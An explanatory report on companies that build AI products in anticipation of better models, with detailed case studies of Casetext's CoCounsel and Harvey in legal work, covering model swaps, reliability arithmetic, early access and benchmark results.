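# Products built for AI models that do not exist yet, and how fast they could spread a sudden jump in capability

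## What it means to build for the next model

Most companies that sell artificial intelligence products pay to use models made by a handful of laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These large language models are programs that answer a written request with text, code or commands for other software. Better models come out every few months, so a company can design a product either for what today's model does well or for work it still gets wrong, counting on a later model to get it right. Legal assistants and coding tools are the best-known examples of products designed for a later model.

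Building for the next model could affect how fast a capability jump spreads, as well as how some startups fare. A capability jump is a large improvement in the best available model that arrives in one release. After a jump, somebody normally still has to write software around the new model, sell it, and teach people to work with it. If a company did all this before the release, its customers might feel the effects much sooner than everyone else. Such a company is a prepared adopter, and so is a customer who already has the software, access and working habits to use a better model soon after release.

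### How a product reaches a model

The product and the model usually run on different companies' computers, which exchange requests and replies in a fixed format called an application programming interface, or API. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to begin by putting a model's name in the `model` field of a request. The rest of the request contains instructions, the user's question, any documents the product has fetched, and a list of tools the model may use, such as a search of the customer's files. The reply contains either an answer or a tool call. If it contains a tool call, the product runs the tool and sends back the result in a new request, repeating this until a reply contains an answer.

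A product that checks suppliers' invoices against a firm's orders, for example, has four layers. The model reads an invoice and judges whether it matches the order. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it instructions, tools, memory and checks. Here it fetches the order and confirms that the sums add up. A model in a scaffold that carries out a task over many steps with little human input is called an agent. The user interface is the screen where a clerk sees the doubtful invoices. Distribution is everything that gets the product to the clerk, which here means the contract with the firm, permission to read its ledger, and the clerk's habit of opening the tool each morning.

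A model swap replaces a product's model and keeps the rest of the product. In principle, it takes one line of code. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* has developers change "claude-fable-5-1" to "claude-fable-5-2" and describes the move as "mostly drop-in", but it also lists four changes that can break working code. One is that, on most platforms, the new model rejects an older tool for operating a computer screen. The model's behaviour also changes. At high effort settings, Anthropic saw the new model start extra agents to review its own work, and such agents can account for a large part of a session's cost. The guide therefore gives developers a checklist that includes rerunning their own tests and measuring cost and speed again.

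The scaffold's instructions also go out of date. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) highlighted OpenAI's advice to treat GPT-5.5 as "a new model family to tune for, not a drop-in replacement". OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* explains that older instructions often spell out every step because earlier models needed the help, and that a better model can give narrower or more mechanical answers when given them. So code that makes up for a model's weakness is no longer needed once the weakness is gone, while code that connects the model to the customer's ledger stays useful with any model.

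The clerk opens the same screen under the same contract and may not notice the swap. Some swaps do require new terms, though. Anthropic requires 30-day data retention for Claude Fable 5.2 and does not offer the model under its older zero-retention arrangements unless it expressly authorises this. A product maker that has promised its customers zero retention would have to renegotiate before it could switch to the model.

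Companies that build on AI models cannot keep using the same one for long. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model, unless safety or legal reasons require it to act sooner; it shuts down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gave users of Claude Opus 4.5 two months' notice, from 23 November 2026 to 22 January 2027. Products that use the name `chat-latest` change models without any change to their code, because OpenAI moves that name to newer models, though it recommends its GPT-6 family for production use instead. Companies therefore have to get practised at switching models, whether or not they are betting on future ones.

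### Three bets on a better model

The least speculative way to build ahead is to use early access, in which a laboratory lets chosen companies use a model before its public release. These companies can test their products on the model itself, but they still have to guess its release date, its price, and how many rivals have the same access. Companies compete for early access. In 20VC's *Sam Altman & Brad Lightcap @ OpenAI*, a 2024 podcast interview, Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, said that some companies kept asking when the next model would come out and wanted to be the first to try it.

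A company that builds a product before any model is capable enough for it can rely only on the trend in model capabilities. It may correctly predict that models will improve but misjudge when, or which skill will improve first. A laboratory that builds for its own future models, as Anthropic did with Claude Code, at least knows what it is training.

Other companies win customers first, with a product that only partly works. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave an example in the same interview. The makers of an AI medical adviser had told him that morning where the model fell short. They said their product was already useful for some things, and that a model that did somewhat better on certain measures would open up several more businesses. Such a company builds distribution and earns revenue while it waits for a more capable model. However, customers who try a poor product could decide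 that the whole idea is bad and not come back when the product improves.

### Why a modest gain can make a product usable

Suppose a task takes 20 steps and one wrong step ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the task about 36% of the time (0.95^20). Raising its accuracy on each step to 99% more than doubles that success rate, to about 82%.

What this means to a user depends on the price of failure. Say a finished task saves an hour. At 36% the agent saves time on balance only if finding and cleaning up a failed attempt takes less than about 34 minutes. At 82% it is worth using even if each failure costs four and a half hours. The first agent is a demonstration and the second is a product, and a benchmark of single steps would show them as near neighbours. (The gain looks less modest from the other side: mistakes have fallen from five in a hundred steps to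 one.)

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives a general formula for the same arithmetic. With step accuracy p, the longest task that an agent completes with probability s has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For an even chance of success, that is about 14 steps at 95% accuracy and 69 at 99%. The paper assumes that step accuracy is independent and constant through the task, and that the model never corrects itself.

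Both assumptions fail in practice, with opposite effects. Sinha and colleagues gave models the trivial job of looking up numbers in a supplied list and keeping a running total. Nearly all the models they tested got the first step right almost every time, but the best of these, answering without written reasoning, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. Part of the cause was that earlier errors made later ones more likely. When the researchers planted wrong answers in a model's history, its accuracy on later steps dropped. This happened with larger models too, but not with models that reason before answering. Among the reasoning models of 2025, GPT-5 could carry out over 2,100 steps in one go, and the runner-up could carry out 432.

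Self-correction, by contrast, raises the success rate. If an agent that gets 95% of steps right notices and repairs half its mistakes, its uncorrected error rate falls to 2.5% per step, and it completes the 20-step task about 60% of the time. If it repairs four in five, it does as well as an agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs nothing.

The scaffold can supply some of that correction without a better model. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) split the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks into its million-odd single moves. For each move, they made fresh calls to the model, with only the information needed for that move, until one answer led by a set number of votes. The system finished without a mistake, even with fairly small models. By their formula, which assumes independent votes and a single wrong alternative, a 95%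 model with a required lead of two votes gets 99.7% of steps right, and the 20-step task then succeeds about 95% of the time. But the puzzle has a known plan and answers that a program can compare exactly, and few office tasks divide up so neatly. In the running-total experiments, Sinha and colleagues got only marginal gains from majority voting, so the narrow context of each call may matter as much as the votes.

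Real tasks seem to roughly resemble the 20-step chain. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the research organisation METR timed people on tasks and then ran agents on them. The tasks that agents completed 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they completed half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that METR's data roughly fit a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time, which means that doubling a task's length squares the success rate. Under that model, and at the pace of progress METR measured at the time, agents would need about four more years to reach 99% reliability on tasks they could already complete half the time.

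Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026, when he accepted a new analysis in which the risk of failure falls as a task proceeds (*Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*). He added that two curves fit the data about equally well but differ twentyfold on the length of task that agents can complete with 99% reliability. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, then proved that curves of this type cannot show whether the risk falls within a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, produces the same apparent decline. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. Zhao cites a finding that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

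A 36% success rate could mean that the agent fails at random about two times in three, which would make it nearly useless. It could also mean that the agent nearly always succeeds on about a third of the customer's tasks and almost never on the others. In that case, the company can sell it for those tasks now and wait for better models to handle the rest.

### Altman's advice and the objection to it

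The best-known case for designing ahead comes from an interview with Altman and Lightcap released on 15 April 2024 (20VC, 2024). The host, the investor Harry Stebbings, said he was staying away from companies that build on top of models because OpenAI kept releasing products that "killed the whole industry". Altman replied that a startup could either assume that the model would not get better and build "all these little things on top of it", or assume that models would keep improving at the same pace. He thought 95% of the world should bet on improvement, but that many startups had done the opposite. OpenAI would "steamroll" those startups simply by doing its job, he said. Lightcap suggested that investors ask whether a hundredfold improvement in the model would excite the company.

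The advice is sound and follows from the difference in how long the two kinds of scaffold code last, but it does not fully answer Stebbings. A startup may build exactly what a better model needs, only for the model's maker to sell the same thing without paying a supplier and with the earliest access to the model. Earlier in the interview, Altman said that lasting advantage would come from the model most personalised to its user, with the user's whole context and connections to everything else the user does. That adds to the worry, because it describes the user interface and distribution, the layers a startup would hope to own. Altman is also a supplier who gains when more companies build on OpenAI's models. Olson (2024), writing in *Fortune* as head of the startup Consensus, called building such a company exciting and "equal parts terrifying", and named Altman's remark among the reasons.

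In 2026, according to The AI Corner's *Sam Altman*, Altman still expected rapid model progress, with perhaps as much in the next six months as in the previous two years.

### When building early pays

Let p be the chance that the next model suffices, V the value of the head start, and C the cost of building early and waiting. Building early pays when

p × V > C.

V is easy to overstate because it is only the advantage over a rival who starts work on release day, which is usually much smaller than the whole value of the product. If the head start is worth $10 million, and building and waiting cost $3 million, building early is worthwhile only if there is a better than 30% chance that the next model will be good enough for the product.

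Suppose the company builds the product and the model disappoints. If $2 million of the $3 million went on building, that money is gone either way, and the company now only has to weigh the $1 million cost of another wait against the same prize, which a 10% chance of success is enough to justify. So a company can reasonably wait through several disappointing releases at odds too low to have justified starting, as long as V doesn't fall, which it may if rivals use the delay to catch up.

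The three bets affect different terms of the inequality. Early access raises p towards 1, but V shrinks if competitors have the model too. A partly working product lowers C by bringing in revenue. Building before any model is capable leaves p low and C high, so it needs a large V. The threat from the model's maker reduces V, while workarounds that the next model makes pointless add to C. V also depends on what the head start consists of. A competitor with good engineers might copy a scaffold in weeks, but would take longer to sign contracts and earn the trust of a firm's security department.

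### Four dates

To find out whether a head start reached anyone, it helps to keep four dates apart.

1. Model release: the day the public can use the model.
2. Availability in the product: the day customers can use it there. With early access this can be the same day.
3. Regular use by customers: the point at which people do their ordinary work with the new capability. A signed contract or an opened account does not show this.
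4. Measured benefit: the point at which someone has compared results with and without it, in hours, errors or money.

The diffusion lag is the time between a capability becoming available and being widely and effectively used. Companies like to announce the first two dates, and preparation can bring them very close together, but the later two depend on customers. Lightcap said in 2024 that large companies were adopting AI more slowly than developers were, and that the way firms calculate returns leaves out the time saved when a worker finishes a two-day task in two minutes. Altman said more broadly in the same conversation that "societal inertia is just a big deal". People disagree about whether that inertia must always slow new technology down.

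OpenAI's executives also conceded to 20VC that progress looked "very punctuated externally", though it felt smooth inside the company. If one of those jumps were very large, and products built in anticipation of it already had scaffolds, contracts and daily users, would the new capability reach those users within days, or would its spread stall until people caught up?

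## CoCounsel: a legal assistant ready before GPT-4 was public

Several hundred lawyers were using GPT-4 in their work before OpenAI released it to the public on 14 March 2023. They used it through CoCounsel, an assistant for legal research and document review that the American company Casetext had launched 13 days earlier, on 1 March.

### From a private demonstration to a launch

Jake Heller, a lawyer who could program, launched Casetext in 2013 as a free site where volunteer lawyers would annotate court decisions. But lawyers bill by the hour and had little time for unpaid writing, Heller recalled in Stanford Law School's *A Discussion with Casetext Co-Founders Jake Heller, JD ’10, and Pablo Arredondo*. Casetext switched to software that found relevant cases automatically. Heller said in Lightcone's *Why Vertical LLM Agents Are The New $1 Billion SaaS Opportunities* that just before CoCounsel,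 the company had about 120 staff and $15 million to $20 million in annual recurring revenue, and was growing 80% a year.

OpenAI had shown Casetext its earlier models and asked whether they were useful for law, but they weren't. Heller's co-founder Pablo Arredondo said in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI and the Practice of Law* that it took ten minutes to rule out GPT-3. Heller thought GPT-3.5 sounded a bit like a lawyer but made things up wildly. On 16 September 2022, OpenAI showed the two founders GPT-4.

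Accounts differ on how fast the company pivoted. Arredondo said 12 hours and, later in the same interview, 48. The Slow Hunch, a podcast that interviewed Heller, gives two weeks. Heller's more detailed account on Lightcone roughly reconciles these figures. He decided over the weekend, and on Monday showed the model to executives who had come to an off-site meeting expecting to discuss sales targets. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement had at first covered only the two founders, and the rest of the staff learned of the model about a week and a half after the founders first got access. Before then, Heller and a handful of others built a prototype.

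Some employees and board members objected. Staff had watched earlier changes of direction fail, and this time the existing business was doing well. OpenAI let Casetext bring a few customers under the confidentiality agreement, and Heller found that sceptics changed their minds once they saw customers' faces on a video call. The customers didn't know which model they were using.

By launch, more than 400 lawyers had used CoCounsel over 50,000 times, according to the announcement in Legal IT Professionals' *Casetext Unveils CoCounsel, the Groundbreaking AI Legal Assistant Powered by OpenAI Technology*. That averages about 125 uses each in under five and a half months, or roughly one every working day. The figures are Casetext's own, and a few enthusiasts may account for much of the total, but lawyers seem to have been using the product regularly before the model's public release. One firm,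 Fisher Phillips, was already giving it to all of its 500-odd lawyers. Legal IT Insider's *Casetext unveils AI legal assistant* reported that on launch day Casetext could not say which OpenAI model CoCounsel used. Casetext confirmed that it was GPT-4 once the model was out, according to LawSites' *GPT Takes the Bar Exam Again* (2023).

The diffusion lag was five and a half months from the day Casetext saw the model, even though the company was working as fast as it could and already owned a legal search engine. The lag looks negative when counted from the public release because early access let Casetext do that work privately beforehand.

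### How CoCounsel answers a legal question

Heller's team began with the result a lawyer wanted and asked how the best attorney in the world would produce it. For a research memo, the steps were these:

1. Turn the lawyer's question into search queries, perhaps a dozen of them.
2. Run the queries against a database of cases, statutes and regulations, which might return a hundred results for each.
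3. Read every result and take notes on whatever bears on the question.
4. Arrange the notes into an outline.
5. Write the memo, with citations to the sources.

Ordinary software could run the searches. CoCounsel used prompts, the written instructions a product sends to a model, for most of the other work. A single memo might need one or two dozen prompts.

CoCounsel used the database because GPT-4 could not reliably recall the law. Arredondo asked it about a case from his own time in practice and got a false answer. When he objected, the model's reply defended the answer and cited a web address that led nowhere. Such confident fabrications are called hallucinations. To prevent them, Casetext used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first finds real documents and the model then answers from their text. Casetext's search engine could match passages that had no keywords in common.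 Its engineers also split documents carefully, so that a question in a witness's testimony stayed with its answer. Conventional code then checked that each quotation appeared in the case.

For each prompt, the team wrote ideal answers and compared the output with them, starting with a few dozen tests and eventually running thousands. When a prompt failed, they added an instruction and ran the tests again, because fixing one mistake could easily cause another. A "Trust Team" of engineers and lawyers spent nearly 4,000 hours on this work, using more than 30,000 legal questions. Casetext tried about 16 skills, its name for these chains of prompts, and launched with far fewer. It withdrew a popular tool for building timelines because the results weren't good enough.

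Heller was much too optimistic when he told Lightcone that a prompt which passes even a hundred tests will very probably handle the next hundred thousand inputs without a mistake. A prompt that fails 3% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of passing a hundred random tests in a row (0.97^100), and it would then get about 3,000 of the next hundred thousand inputs wrong. A chain of 20 such prompts would run without an error only about 54% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a thousand with about 95% confidence takes around 3,000 straight passes, and works only if the tests resemble what users ask. Casetext ended up writing thousands of tests, which is closer to the number needed than Heller's hundred.

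### What Casetext already had

The search engine, Parallel Search, was older than GPT-4. Around 2018, Casetext trained its own version of BERT, an early Google language model, on American case law, at first to spot when one court had overruled another in unusual words. Arredondo said in early 2024 that CoCounsel still used Parallel Search because it beat the newer alternatives the company had tried. Casetext also had the text of the law, a record of which cases cited which, and paying customers from Manhattan firms to solo lawyers.

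After seeing GPT-4, Casetext wrote the prompts for the new skills, tests for those prompts, and the user interface. Some of the skills were for lawyers who negotiate deals, a group it had barely sold to before. Casetext also had to get OpenAI's content filters removed, because legal files are full of descriptions of violence and the model would otherwise have avoided the subject.

Some of the security work was also new. Law firms had always asked about their clients' privacy, but documents now had to pass through GPT-4. Casetext ran the model on dedicated instances, let customers delete their files immediately, and promised not to train models on them. (Arredondo also mentions passing SOC 2, a standard audit of how a company protects data, but doesn't say when.) The promise not to train on customers' files briefly set Casetext apart from OpenAI, whose policy was unclear, but OpenAI then made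 the same promise to businesses.

OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 also gave Casetext help it had not planned for. Heller said that well-paid partners used to see no reason to change how they worked. After the launch, law firms began calling Casetext to ask what it could show them. Casetext had judged ChatGPT's model, GPT-3.5, unfit for lawyers, but ChatGPT still created demand for CoCounsel.

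### What the bar exam result showed

Most American states require lawyers to pass a bar exam, and many use the Uniform Bar Examination. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, gave an early version of GPT-4 all three parts of it. The exam's 400 points are split among 200 multiple-choice questions (200 points), six essay questions (120 points), and two exercises in which candidates use supplied legal materials to produce work such as a memo (80 points). The model got no worked examples, and OpenAI checked that the questions were not in its training data. Arredondo was one of the four authors, so Casetext had a stake in the result.

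GPT-4 scored about 297 points on the Uniform Bar Exam, and 270 is enough to pass in the vast majority of states that use it. On the multiple-choice part it got 75.7% right, compared with 49.2% for an early version of ChatGPT and 68% for the average human candidate. In an earlier paper on GPT-3.5, Katz and Bommarito had predicted that a model would pass within 18 months.

OpenAI advertised the score as being in the top 10% of test-takers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4’s bar exam performance*, traced that figure to a score chart from an Illinois exam held in February, when most candidates are people who failed in July. Against other groups the model did less well:

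| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| July candidates | 68th percentile | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th or 48th | 69th | 15th |

Martínez gives both figures for the whole exam among those who passed. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but doubted how the original team had graded the written answers. Katz's team rejected the criticism, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Martínez seems to be right about the percentile, since a chart dominated by people retaking the exam is a poor basis for comparing GPT-4 with lawyers. The dispute does not affect the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, as Martínez agrees.

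The exam is weak evidence about legal work. It covers general principles, which may differ from the law of any particular state, and practising lawyers don't answer multiple-choice questions. It also mostly rewards remembering the law, which Casetext had decided GPT-4 should not do for its customers. The exercises that supply the materials are closest to what CoCounsel does, but they carry only a fifth of the points and belong to the written half, where the grading is in doubt. Casetext learned more from its own tests about whether the product would work.

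### How often legal research tools went wrong

In 2023, Casetext claimed that retrieval was "eliminating" hallucinations. Magesh and Surani (2024) checked such claims in *Hallucination-Free?*, which they describe as the first preregistered test of AI legal research tools, meaning that they committed to a method before collecting results. They tested Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 used as a general chatbot.

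CoCounsel was not one of those three tools, so the study gives no error rate for it. But the study does undermine the claim about retrieval, which all these products relied on. Checking that a case exists and that a quotation is genuine does not stop a model from misunderstanding the case, and Arredondo admitted that CoCounsel sometimes misread what a judge had written.

These results are from 2024 and are weak evidence of the error rates of tools on sale today. Apart from a comparison of legal tools by the evaluation firm Vals AI, the closest newer figure comes from the seller, Thomson Reuters. In *Rebuilding for the Agent Era*, Hron (2026), writing as the company's chief technology officer, reported that a new version of CoCounsel completed 76% of realistic tasks from start to finish, as judged by legal experts. The test covered hundreds of research, drafting and analysis tasks, which the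 company chose itself. A task completion rate also cannot be compared directly with a hallucination rate. Still, a tool that fails about one task in four is useful only if the lawyer can easily tell which tasks it failed. Thomson Reuters now sells a feature that checks whether a cited authority supports the point made, which should help.

### The sale and the rebuilding

Casetext began talks with Thomson Reuters, the owner of the Westlaw legal database, about two months after launching CoCounsel. Thomson Reuters agreed in June 2023 to buy Casetext for $650 million in cash and completed the purchase by August. Orrick's *Thomson Reuters Acquires Legal AI Firm Casetext for $650 Million* (2023) reports that Casetext had more than 10,000 law firms and corporate legal departments as customers. Lightcone's host said Casetext's valuation had reached $100 million in its first ten years.

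For some time CoCounsel ran almost entirely on GPT-4. Arredondo said Casetext never automatically switched to OpenAI's latest version, because a model that was better overall might be worse at what lawyers needed. As a result, he said, customers always waited for improvements. Longer context windows, which let a model take in more text at once, were disappointing at first because the models overlooked things in the middle. Arredondo compared them to a boat with seats for a hundred people that sinks if more than ten get in.

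The team also kept tests that every model had failed. In one, they slightly altered the quotations in a real 40-page legal brief and asked what the lawyer had got wrong about a case. Earlier models found nothing wrong. OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024 that reasons before answering, detected changes as small as an "and" turned into "neither nor". With tests like these, a company can tell soon after a release whether a new model makes another product possible.

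The chains of prompts became harder to manage and use over time. Hron wrote that Thomson Reuters had kept adding skills until directing each request to the right one grew complicated and users had to learn which skills existed and how to combine them. The company therefore rebuilt the product around an agent that plans its own steps, using the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, but kept the search tools and legal content. Thomson Reuters' *From capability to confidence* quotes Matthew Heagerty, who joined Casetext before the purchase, as saying that this design was not possible when CoCounsel launched.

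Customers got the new version in stages. Thomson Reuters (2026) announced a beta on 20 April. In June, every American customer got a switch for moving between the old and new versions (LawSites, *Thomson Reuters Opens Early Access to the Next Generation of CoCounsel Legal*, 2026). General release in the United States followed on 20 August. One part, which reviews up to 10,000 documents at a time, runs on Thomson, the company's own legal model.

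It is hard to say how much lawyers use CoCounsel. In March 2026 Hron wrote that a million people had access to it, and in August Thomson Reuters announced that a million professionals "rely on" it. People with access may not rely on it, and the CoCounsel name also covers products for tax and accounting. In November the chief executive, Steve Hasker, called customers' engagement with the new legal version "very encouraging" but gave no number. There is even less evidence of measured benefit. Heller told Stanford Law School that the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted prisoners, believed it had halved a four-year backlog of case files after it began using CoCounsel, but that is a customer's estimate passed on by the seller.

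### Was it a bet?

Casetext turned down each OpenAI model that was too weak for lawyers and went on selling search. It committed its staff to CoCounsel only after trying a model that was good enough, so the product was mostly not built for a model that did not exist yet. Casetext did not have to pay for its early access to the model.

By a rough estimate, building CoCounsel early was a good bet. If each of Casetext's 120 staff cost $200,000 a year (an assumption), five and a half months of everyone's time cost about $11 million. Casetext's value rose by about $550 million. If only a tenth of that came from being early, the head start was worth $55 million, and a one in five chance of success would have justified the effort. The odds were surely better than that, since GPT-4 was already answering legal questions on Heller's laptop.

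Casetext still faced the usual risks of early access, including that rivals had it too. Thomson Reuters calls the access exclusive, but Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Arredondo for The Cognitive Revolution, was an ordinary OpenAI customer and had a preview at about the same time. Companies again depended on a laboratory's choice of partners in 2026, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations first.

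In Legal Current's *Podcast Highlights*, Heller called Casetext's years of work on AI, rather than CoCounsel alone, a long-term bet that had "got kind of lucky with the timing". That work produced the search engine and the friendship with OpenAI's researchers, and it covered its costs through products that worked with the models available at the time. A rival with the same engineers and database, but no friends at OpenAI, would have started when GPT-4 became public on 14 March 2023. At Casetext's pace, it would have been ready in late August, the same month Thomson Reuters completed its purchase of Casetext.

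## Harvey: selling to law firms first and changing the models underneath

On 15 February 2023, a month before OpenAI released GPT-4, the international law firm Allen & Overy announced that more than 3,500 of its lawyers would get an AI assistant called Harvey. The startup behind it, also called Harvey, had launched the year before. Like Casetext, it had early access to GPT-4, but it had no search engine or older business to rely on. It won over a very large firm first, worked out much of the product there, and has since changed the product's underlying models many times.

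### The Allen & Overy trial

Harvey's founders, Winston Weinberg and Gabe Pereyra, were roommates. Weinberg was a first-year lawyer at O'Melveny & Myers in Los Angeles, and Pereyra had been a researcher at DeepMind and Meta. In 2022 they built a chatbot on GPT-3 to answer legal questions from Reddit and sent it to people at OpenAI, including its general counsel, according to Fortune (2025). That December, Harvey became one of the first four companies in OpenAI's startup fund, according to Tech.az's *Harvey, OpenAI-backed legal AI startup, begins using Google and Anthropic models*.

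Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins, who teach a course on AI and law at Harvard, describe the founders' thinking in Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *Harvey's strategic evolution* (2026). The founders ignored the usual advice to pick one narrow task, such as drafting nondisclosure agreements, because they believed that "the models are the product". A broad assistant gains from almost any improvement in the model, and its makers write less scaffold code that a later model could make pointless. On the other hand, it does less to make up for the model's weaknesses in the meantime. (Roberts and Wilkins date Harvey's access to GPT-4 to six months before ChatGPT, or about May 2022. Casetext first saw the model that September, so this is probably too early.)

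Allen & Overy began its trial of Harvey in November 2022. By the end, about 3,500 lawyers had asked around 40,000 questions for their client work, the Law Gazette reported. That is about 11 questions each in three months, or less than one a week, whereas Casetext's testers averaged roughly one every working day. A small group may also have asked most of the questions. If a tenth of the lawyers asked nine-tenths of them, 350 people used Harvey about a hundred times each and the rest tried it once or twice.

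*A&O announces exclusive launch partnership with Harvey* (2023) reports that 3,500 lawyers across 43 offices would have access to Harvey, but not how many went on to use it regularly. The founders told LawSites, for *As Allen & Overy Deploys GPT-based Legal App Harvey Firmwide* (2023), that Allen & Overy had used Harvey in 50 languages and 250 practice areas, which sounds like lawyers trying a new tool on whatever work they had. Still, the trial gave Harvey a famous customer and showed the startup early on what stops a large firm from using AI.

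### Harvey's own model and how long its lead lasted

Harvey first planned to fine-tune a model (train it further on chosen examples) for each law firm, and even for a single lawsuit, according to *Allen & Overy Announces Legal AI Product*. It then worked with OpenAI on a custom model for American case law. They started with Delaware cases, expanded to the rest of the country, and added the equivalent of 10 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process).

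To test the model, Harvey showed lawyers at ten of the largest law firms answers from the custom model and GPT-4 side by side. The lawyers preferred the custom model's answer 97% of the time, and OpenAI also reports an 83% increase in factual responses. Such a strong preference is unlikely to be chance, but the lawyers haven't necessarily checked the answers they preferred. The 83% increase is hard to interpret without a baseline, since it could mean a rise from 50% to 92% or from 10% to 18%. OpenAI also had a stake in the results, as Harvey's investor and supplier.

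The rest of the market soon caught up with Harvey's models. In August 2024, Harvey's assistant scored 74% on the company's own legal test, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 61%. On 13 May 2025, Harvey announced that seven models, three of them from companies other than OpenAI, now beat that assistant. Harvey had adapted all seven to its product, so this alone does not show that an unmodified model was better. But Google (2025) reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview scored 85% through the ordinary API. *Harvey at $75M ARR* (2025), by the investment research firm Sacra, concludes that better general models pushed Harvey to stop presenting itself as the maker of a special legal model.

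Fine-tuning is at a disadvantage here because the extra training applies to only one base model. When a better base model comes out, a company has to repeat the training, and may find that the new model no longer needs it.

In the same announcement, Harvey added models from Anthropic and Google. By default the product chooses a model for each piece of work, but lawyers can choose one themselves. Harvey had found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was good at drafting but weak on the hearsay rules, which other companies' models handled better. Choosing the best model for each step should also reduce the errors that build up over a long task.

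In August 2026 Harvey went back to training a model. The model, Tenet, starts from Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download) from the Chinese company Moonshot. Harvey called Tenet a research preview and was still working to bring it into the product, so The Next Web's *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here* was premature in declaring that Harvey had stopped renting the models its business depends on.

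### What stays when the model changes

The more ordinary parts of Harvey have lasted. Contrary Research divides the product into Assistant, which answers questions about up to 50 documents at once; Vault, which holds a firm's documents; Knowledge, which covers research sources; and Workflows, which are prepared sequences of steps for particular jobs. A customer can store up to 100,000 documents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Harvey raises $550M more to develop AI tools for legal teams* (2026). Customers don't have to load any of this again when Harvey changes models.

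Controlling who can see files matters as much as storing them. A law firm may act for two competitors and must keep each one's files from the lawyers who work for the other. Roberts and Wilkins say Harvey invested early in separating client matters, connecting to firms' existing systems and giving administrators control. A rival with a better model would still have to do this work.

Harvey also bars all its model suppliers from retaining customers' data, having people review it or training models on it. Grupen (2026) calls these standards non-negotiable in *Why Harvey is Multi-Model by Design*. They reassure law firms but could delay a switch to a model like Claude Fable 5.2, which normally comes with 30-day data retention.

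Some of the most durable material comes from customers. In October 2026 the American firm Latham & Watkins teamed up with Harvey to build tools for setting up investment funds (Lewallen, 2026, *Latham teams up with Harvey to develop AI fund formation tools*). If such tools consist of documents, instructions and checks, the firm can keep them when the underlying model changes. Harvey is also experimenting with storing a firm's knowledge in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which revives its 2023 plan. In tests on invented client files, this cut the cost of a search by 90%. But the firm would have to pay for the training again with each new base model.

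### What BigLaw Bench measures

Harvey needs its own tests to decide which model to use for each task. It published a version of these tests, BigLaw Bench, in August 2024. Harvey's lawyers modelled the tasks on the time entries that law firms use to bill clients (*Introducing BigLaw Bench*, 2024). One task is to write a chronology of events from five trial exhibits and list the contradictions in them.

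For each task, the lawyers listed the points that a good answer must make, weighted by importance, and the faults that would cost the user time, such as invented facts or irrelevant material. The score is then

answer score = (points earned − points lost) / points available.

If a memo can earn 20 points, a model that earns 17 and loses 2 for inventing a clause scores 75%. Harvey describes this as the share of a lawyer-quality piece of work that the model has completed, not the share of answers it got right. A separate source score covers citations. For example, if the answer must give a termination fee of $10 million, the model also has to cite the document that proves it.

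The answer scores below come from Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Launches Legal GenAI Evaluation System* (2024), Lichtenberg's *Even as hallucinations show up in legal filings* (2026), Harvey's posts on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 (both 2026), and Google.

| Reported | System | Answer score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August–September 2024 | GPT-4o | 61% | Artificial Lawyer |
| August–September 2024 | Harvey's own assistant | 74% | Artificial Lawyer |
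| May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 85.0% | Google |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 89.8% | Harvey |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 91.0% | Harvey |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 91.7% | Harvey |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | Lichtenberg |

In 2024, Harvey's own work raised its score on the test 13 points above GPT-4o's. By 2026, OpenAI's models had gained about 31 points without that work. The later gains are small partly because scores are already close to the maximum. Even so, GPT-5.5 got a perfect score on only 43% of tasks, so more than half its answers still had something missing or wrong.

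Harvey wrote the questions and the marking scheme, and it sells a product that depends on the results. It also works with the laboratories to improve their models on legal work, so some of the rise may come from models getting better specifically at this kind of task. The trend is still believable because Harvey announced that other companies' models had overtaken its own, which a company looking for flattering results would be unlikely to do.

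Results on a newer Harvey test, the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), are much less encouraging. In each task, an agent gets a client's files and a short request from a partner. The main measure counts a task as done only if the work meets every criterion. Fireworks AI's *Post-Training Kimi K3 with Harvey for Long-Horizon Legal Work* defends this standard because legal work is so exacting. Harvey says Tenet completed almost twice as many tasks as Kimi K3, a gain of nine percentage points. This implies that Tenet completed a little under a fifth of the tasks, yet it ranked second among the models compared. On a separate set of contract tasks, it gained two points, which is one task on a 50-task test.

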